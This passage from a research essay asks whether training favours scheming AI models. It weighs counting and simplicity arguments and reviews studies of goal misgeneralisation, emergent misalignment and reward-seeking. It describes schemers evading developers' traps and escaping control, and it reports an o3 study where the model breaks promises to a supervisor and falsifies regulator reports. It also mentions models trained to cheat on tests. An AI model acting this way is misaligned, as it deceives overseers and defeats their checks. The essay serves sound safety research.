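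The schemer doesn't have to store a separate instruction to follow the training objective, but it still needs the knowledge to work out what the objective is. The remaining difference is between the aligned model's pointer to what its developers want and the schemer's own goal. Hubinger thinks a reliable pointer is hard to specify. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raised it. A model could learn to serve whatever a particular computer stores, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. Each of these could match the developers' wishes for a while and then stop matching them. A schemer avoids this problem because it has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards.

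### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith makes the most concrete attempt to estimate the saving. He distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it. Code length depends on the programming language. He mostly uses the parameter count, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

He starts with an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer's goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

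The real saving should be much smaller, because the schemer has to understand honesty anyway. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic that values imperfection and impermanence. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to understand, but it isn't clear that a model which understands both would need more parameters to pursue it. To bound the number of parameters needed to point to a goal, he imagines a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Each can have a different 50-bit label, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that leads to good training performance without scheming has a label of roughly average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, which is one part in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

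Carlsmith therefore considers the benefits of simplicity "quite small" and finds the simplicity argument less persuasive than the counting argument. The most convincing reason for simplicity to matter, in his view, is that it frees parameters that can improve the model's performance. If that is the reason, it makes sense that the benefits are small, because fifty more parameters would make no noticeable difference to a model with a trillion.

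If training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, saving the same 50 bits would multiply the odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. This is because each bit a solution must fix halves the number of parameter settings that implement it, however many other parameters there are. Carlsmith recognises that simplicity could matter this much if training favoured it for its own sake, but sees no reason to expect that. The theorems and random-sampling experiments provide some reason, at least for the distribution of functions before training.

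Counting by volume also lowers the odds of scheming if scheming requires extra machinery. Fixing two 32-bit weights to exact values takes 64 bits, more than the whole saving. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning a schemer needs might take additional parameters as well as additional time. A small difference in what the weights must specify could therefore reverse the odds in either direction, and estimates based on dictionary sizes and imaginary concept labels are too imprecise to establish a difference that small.

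The assumption that training strongly favours simple goals also seems to predict the wrong goals. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if every task was about gold coins, which Carlsmith doubts. One could reply that goals which come up often in training have shorter descriptions. But the goal the developers specified and the reward itself come up most often, so the schemer's competitors would have shorter descriptions too. This could justify giving the aligned goal the shorter description, as the example does.

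The other problem is the schemer's motive. In the usual story, a model schemes to stop training from changing its goal. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones even when the model performs perfectly, good performance won't protect its goal, and the model has less reason to scheme.

### What scheming costs

In the example, d stands for extra bits, but most discussions of what scheming requires are about extra computation. A schemer has to work out that good performance now serves its goal later. It also has to check for chances to escape human control and avoid the traps its developers set. Carlsmith compares this checking to choosing a safe moment for a crime in a state where the police watch everyone and constantly try to trick people into breaking the law. A schemer that also sabotages its work has to hide the sabotage.

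Carlsmith estimates only the first of these drawbacks. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If it needs ten steps to conclude that it should play along with training, and can't begin the task until then, it loses at least 0.1% of its computation. A simpler goal would save, by his estimate, at most 0.0001% of the parameters, so he guesses that the lost computation matters more.

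The first percentage is 1,000 times the second, but they measure different resources, and nobody knows how much computation is equivalent to a given number of parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy. A network might reason about its goal and work on the task in parallel, or remember its conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning. Storing the conclusion in its weights would save time but use parameters. Training might then keep the stored instruction to do well but discard the goal that led to it, and the model would no longer be a schemer.

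He also imagines two people who spend a million years stacking bricks in the desert, one because they love it and the other to earn money to make paperclips. He expects the first to be better at it, because the habits and tastes that come with caring about a task also help in doing it. If the same is true of AI, schemers have another disadvantage, though he considers this more speculative.

One can convert a drop in performance into bits if training behaves like a Bayesian learner, which multiplies the weight of each setting by e^(−N × excess loss) after N examples. If scheming raises the average loss by 0.00001 nats, then after a million examples the schemer's weight falls by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which corresponds to a d of 14.4 bits. In the example, this would turn odds of 32 to 1 for misalignment into about 690 to 1 for alignment. An increase in loss too small to notice on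 any one example can therefore matter more than thousands of possible goals.

However, the extra reasoning affects the loss only if the network could have used the same steps to perform better. A large network might have layers to spare, particularly on easy tasks. This is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about training that puts models under strong pressure to perform optimally. He also fears that training might reach a schemer early and stay there, even if a different model would score slightly better.

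### Bits from scratch and bits given the training data

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger expresses how strongly training favours a deceptive model over an aligned one as the number of bits by which we are "underwater". In the example, we are 5 bits underwater at d = 0, or 15 if we count goals. Hubinger thinks developers could perhaps make up 10 bits with something as simple as ensembling, which combines several models. A gap of 10,000 bits might require them to rethink training entirely. He doesn't know which figure is closer.

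The larger figure also appears in a conversation between Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares. Fernandez said he used to put the chance of alignment by default at about one in 2^10,000. He still thought he could defend that estimate if the search were over Python programs. Soares understood the reasoning to be that human values take about 10,000 bits to describe, so a random program has one chance in 2^10,000 of containing them.

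Soares wrote that the relevant quantity is how many bits it takes to specify human values given the training observations, not given only Python's standard library. A system that has learned to predict what people write must already represent a lot about what they want.

In the example, suppose the aligned goal takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch, but 9,980 of them describe things that every successful model has to learn anyway, leaving the same 20 bits as before. Someone who counts all 10,000 bits for the aligned model, but only the 30 bits of each schemer's goal, gets odds of 2^9,985 to 1 in favor of misalignment at d = 0. If they count the shared knowledge for both, the odds are 32 to 1.

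Even after the correction, the remaining bits are not easy to supply, because data that describe human values can teach a model what those values are without causing it to pursue them. Soares still guessed that a model which merely performed well, with nobody trying to align it, would have less than one chance in 2^100 of being aligned "in the very strongest sense". He imagined that for the model to do something valuable with the universe, at least 33 of its features would all have to be set correctly, each with at least 10 possible settings. That gives at least 10^33 combinations, or about 110 bits.

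Soares did not offer his estimate of one in 10^33 as a forecast. He pointed out that people will try to align their models, that the features might be correlated, and that he could be wrong about SGD's biases. Correlation alone could raise the chance to one in 10, if getting one of the 33 features right guaranteed the rest. He said his real question was how the range of possible programs, weighted by length, differs from the range of possible models, weighted by how easily SGD can reach them.

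A critic in the discussion thought the original figure showed that something was badly wrong with the reasoning, because moving from one chance in 2^10,000 to any ordinary probability changes the estimate by thousands of orders of magnitude, which should almost never happen. Another participant suggested treating the figure as the result within one model of the problem, which could be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and alignment is as likely as not in that case, the overall chance of alignment is about 0.5%, and the original figure contributes almost nothing to it.

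The same is true whenever the exponent is very uncertain. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 0 or 10 in the example should average 97% and 3%, which gives 50%. If the difference between the two classes could be anything from 100 bits in favour of alignment to 100 bits against it, the probability of misalignment is close to the probability that the difference favours misalignment by any amount. The number of possible goals affects the forecast only to the extent that it changes that second probability. Carlsmith says his 25% is a gut estimate and that he has not built a quantitative model.

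### Starting from a pretrained model

A measure over random weights also has the wrong starting point if training starts selecting a goal only after the model has learned to predict text. A commenter on Hubinger's argument noted that reinforcement learning on a language model starts from something like the distribution of texts that people write, which is nothing like a mathematically convenient prior.

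The number of bits needed to specify a goal then depends on how readily the pretrained model produces the corresponding behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model set up as an assistant produces a sincerely helpful character once in 16 tries, and a character who secretly pursues a long-term goal of its own once in 4,096. These characters take 4 bits and 12 bits, so the odds are 256 to 1 against the secretive one. The odds are the same whether secretive characters could have 10 possible goals or 10 billion, because the one in 4,096 already includes them all. If the pretraining text were full of treacherous machines, the odds could favour the secretive character instead.

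These odds apply to the characters in a model's output, and further training may change them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) separates the effect of selection from that of a prior over motivations. In its model, a motivation becomes more influential if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Several kinds of motivation could lead to the highest-scoring behaviour, including a desire for reward, a schemer's long-term goal, and a collection of narrower drives that add up to the same behaviour. When motivations lead to identical behaviour in training, selection doesn't favour one over another, so their relative odds depend on the prior.

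If the rewards are flawed, the motivation the developers intended may not be among the highest-scoring ones. For example, a sincerely helpful model might refuse to cheat on a task where cheating earns more reward. If each of 1,000 updates raises the odds of a cheating model relative to the helpful one by 1%, those odds grow by a factor of 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. Odds that started at 256 to 1 in favour of the helpful model would end at about 82 to 1 against it.

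## Goals that trained models have been observed to acquire

When several generalisations fit the same training data, researchers can sometimes train a model and see which one it learns, instead of guessing how many goals are possible or how long their descriptions are. It is harder to tell whether volume caused the result, because the training data or the path that training took could often have produced it too.

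### The agent that learned to go right

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. Going for the coin and going right earn the same reward on all these levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Training again with different random seeds gave the same result.

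A later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), found that such an agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

The training data explain why the agent could ignore the coin without losing reward, but not why it did so in run after run. Something about the network or the training algorithm must have favoured going right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an unintended goal can be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features or because progress towards it brings more frequent feedback. Simpler features might mean a larger volume in parameter space, but frequent feedback would help gradient descent find a goal regardless of its volume. Nobody has measured the volume for going right or for seeking the coin.

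Even "go right" described only part of the system. One component of the agent chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone counting the system's possible goals would first have to choose which component to examine.

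Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in 55.5% of the randomised levels, as the simple program did, it misses the coin in 44.5% of that 2% and so loses the reward in only about 0.9% of all training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough to produce agents that found coins anywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese in a gradually larger area around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

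People disagree about what can be learned from the 2% result. One participant in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay considers it evidence against counting arguments, because training found the simple policy that the researchers wanted even though astronomically many others would collect the coin in all the randomised training levels and do something bizarre elsewhere. Another participant replied that scheming was far beyond this agent, so the result is weak evidence about a model able to collect coins as a means to some other goal.

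The experiment is further evidence that a uniform count over functions makes bad predictions, and it suggests that training finds simple behaviours. But the simple behaviour it found was the wrong one until training included randomised levels, where that behaviour earned less reward. A competent schemer would lose no reward on those levels, so they would not rule it out.

### How far repeated runs agree

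If training's chance of finding a generalisation is proportional to that generalisation's volume, and one has vastly more volume than the others, nearly every run should end with that one. Repeating a run many times therefore gives some idea of how uneven the odds are.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

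The researchers then tested the copies on harder sentence pairs, where simple shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Some copies had evidently learned that shared words mean the second sentence follows from the first, while others had learned something about who did what to whom.

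*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and others of the same 100 models. The models that relied on the shortcut and those that generalised better lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The share of runs that end in each basin estimates the probability that training produces that generalisation, which depends on more than its volume.

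Both kinds of model appeared within 100 runs, so probably either the two basins were roughly comparable in size or the order of the examples determined the result early on. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that a learner with weak biases is equally likely to reach. Training on this data also did little to discourage the shortcut, because it gives the right answer on most ordinary examples.

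Those runs shared their pretrained weights, so they don't measure how much pretraining itself varies. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the five existing ones for small Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters). Training was generally very consistent across runs, apart from some outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of five of these runs at each size. The runs became more alike at first, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, their predictions diverged as they began to use context, although every model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest finished about as different from one another as they had been before training. On rare words, the trained models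 agreed less than the untrained ones, which all give nearly equal probability to every word. Rare words have fewer training examples, which could explain this lower agreement without any appeal to volume.

A small number of training runs can also miss an outcome. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The runs split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. If a misaligned generalisation appeared in one run out of 20, someone who trained five models would have a 77% chance of never seeing it. For the largest models, a laboratory may have only one full run.

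### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code, including harmless ones such as "I am bored". They called this effect emergent misalignment. Similar training data without the harmful element did not produce it. Turner and others then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

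At least two generalisations fit a dataset of bad medical advice. A model trained on thousands of examples could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become harmful in general. Developers who looked only at the training examples could not tell which it had learned, yet ordinary fine-tuning often produces a good deal of the generally harmful behaviour.

Soligo, Turner and others (2026) compared the two solutions directly. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, using two measures:

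- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of weight change. An efficient solution fits the data without moving the weights far.
- Stability is how little the loss rises when someone adds random noise to the trained weights.

Among the results on observed goals, this one comes closest to testing whether a misaligned generalisation fills more parameter space. Both measures are related to volume, but each can rank two solutions in the opposite order from volume.

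Efficiency concerns distance from the starting point. Take a bell-shaped distribution centred on the original model, with standard deviation σ for every weight. The density at distance r from the original model is proportional to e^(−r²/(2σ²)). If the general solution lies at distance 1 and the narrow one at distance 2, the density is e^(3/(2σ²)) times as high at the general solution. That is a factor of 4.5 if σ is 1 and about 10^65 if σ is 0.1, so the size of the advantage depends on the choice of σ. Density also has to be multiplied by the size of the region. If there are 1,000 weights and the narrow region is 10% wider in every direction, it is about 10^41 times as large, which would easily outweigh a factor of 4.5.

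Stability depends on the average steepness of the loss around a solution, while volume depends on the product of the steepness in all directions. Suppose the loss near a solution is ½(μ1·x² + μ2·y²), where x and y are the changes in two weights, and suppose the noise has variance s² in each direction.

| Solution | μ1 | μ2 | Average rise in loss after noise | Area with a loss rise of at most ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
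| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 s² | 6.3 ε |
| B | 0.01 | 3 | 1.5 s² | 36.3 ε |

Solution B is less stable than A but has almost six times the area, because it is so flat in one direction. With 100 such pairs of weights, noise would still degrade B only 1.5 times as much as A, but B's volume would be about 10^76 times A's.

Like volume, both measures change when someone rescales the weights without altering the model's behaviour. Researchers often produce emergent misalignment by training a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the network that can be rescaled this way because its effect is the product of two matrices. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* makes the same objection to many measures of flatness. It also separates the claim that flat solutions generalise better from the claim that gradient descent favours large volumes. Counting arguments over parameter settings need the second claim, which a stability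 test can't establish.

The comparison also covers only the solutions that the researchers trained. Still, a solution that lies close to the original model and tolerates noise is a reasonable candidate for having a large volume, and the agreement between the two measures makes this more plausible.

The implications for schemers are less clear, because the training data were harmful. No aligned model fits such data, so the possible outcomes were two kinds of misbehaviour. If training favours general solutions whatever their content, then good examples should tend to produce a model that behaves well everywhere rather than only in the situations training covered, which would count against scheming. But a schemer also follows a general rule (do whatever serves its long-term goal), so a preference for generality might not favour an aligned model over a schemer.

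Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative solutions by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run was both better aligned and a closer fit to the training data. The largest difference in alignment between such pairs shrank as they tested on more questions, so they found no sign of a better-aligned solution that fitted equally well. This would be expected if the misaligned region were much the largest, but also if all the schedules led to the same nearby solution. A narrow solution could exist that none of these schedules would reach.

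### What the fine-tuning data can explain

Several studies from 2026 suggest that misalignment spreads less generally than the name "emergent misalignment" implies. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted the spread from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal activity on each test question and measured its distance from the average activity on the training questions. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

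The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code with the same content, and did the reverse with insecure code. Across the models and data sets they tested, models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers 52.5% less often on average than models trained on the text versions. If fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil character, the format should have made little difference.

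Models trained on different harmful data also did not seem to share a single general solution. Earlier work had found that such models developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Measuring the volume of "general misalignment" would therefore require adding up the volumes of several different kinds of solution.

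Some of the effect may come from a loss of earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the answers with the most negative votes produced more misalignment, but training on the most highly rated answers also produced some. A model that has lost some of its trained caution or tendency to refuse has not necessarily acquired a harmful goal.

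Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment, then tried to reverse it by training the model on safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, a difference that is lost when the results are described in terms of goals. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

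The usual scoring method, which relies on eight questions and another language model as judge, adds to the uncertainty. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning data sets and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

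An explanation based on data is compatible with one based on volume. If a model represents medical and financial questions in similar ways, most small weight changes that alter its answers to one will also alter its answers to the other. Changing only one set of answers requires setting the weights more precisely, which leaves a smaller volume of suitable weights. Li and colleagues' distances might therefore roughly indicate which generalisations occupy a large volume near a pretrained model. But Li and colleagues predicted the spread of misalignment without measuring volume, and their results would look the same if gradient descent simply carried each change over to similar questions.

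### Reward-seeking that nobody planted

Researchers supplied the harmful examples in the fine-tuning experiments, so training meant only to make a model more capable gives stronger evidence about unplanned motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at four points during such a run, before any safety training. They looked for reward-seeking, which they define as behaviour that depends on what the model believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

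A reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the model and fine-tuned each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. The second set reversed the two preferences. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should become more honest with the first set, and a reward-seeker should become more honest with the second.

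In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its programming task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used neutral programming style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, rose during training. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little.

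The researchers examined several other explanations, including that the later model had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the trend. However, when they tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly pointed towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The increase in o3 was also weaker on some tasks than on others.

The result doesn't show that o3 was scheming. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that value reward for its own sake, which Carlsmith counts as non-schemers, and models that seek reward to protect some other goal. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two.

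The result is ambiguous evidence about volume for another reason. Reward-seeking grew during the run, so the starting weights alone do not explain it. Flawed rewards could have selected for reward-seeking, as they did for cheating in Mallen and Shlegeris's model, even if it occupied much less parameter space. Volume might also have helped, because "do what the grader rewards" is a single rule that works on many different tasks. A run with a grader that always matched its developers' intentions would help separate these explanations, because flawed rewards could not cause any growth that remained.

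Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The training had rewarded cheating but not any particular style of code, so the models had apparently learned something broader than specific ways to cheat. As with emergent misalignment, the training examples were consistent with the broader lesson but did not require it.

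Varying the training environments worked in CoinRun but may not work here. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker which correctly anticipates its grader gets full reward in every training environment, so adding more varied environments would not penalise it.
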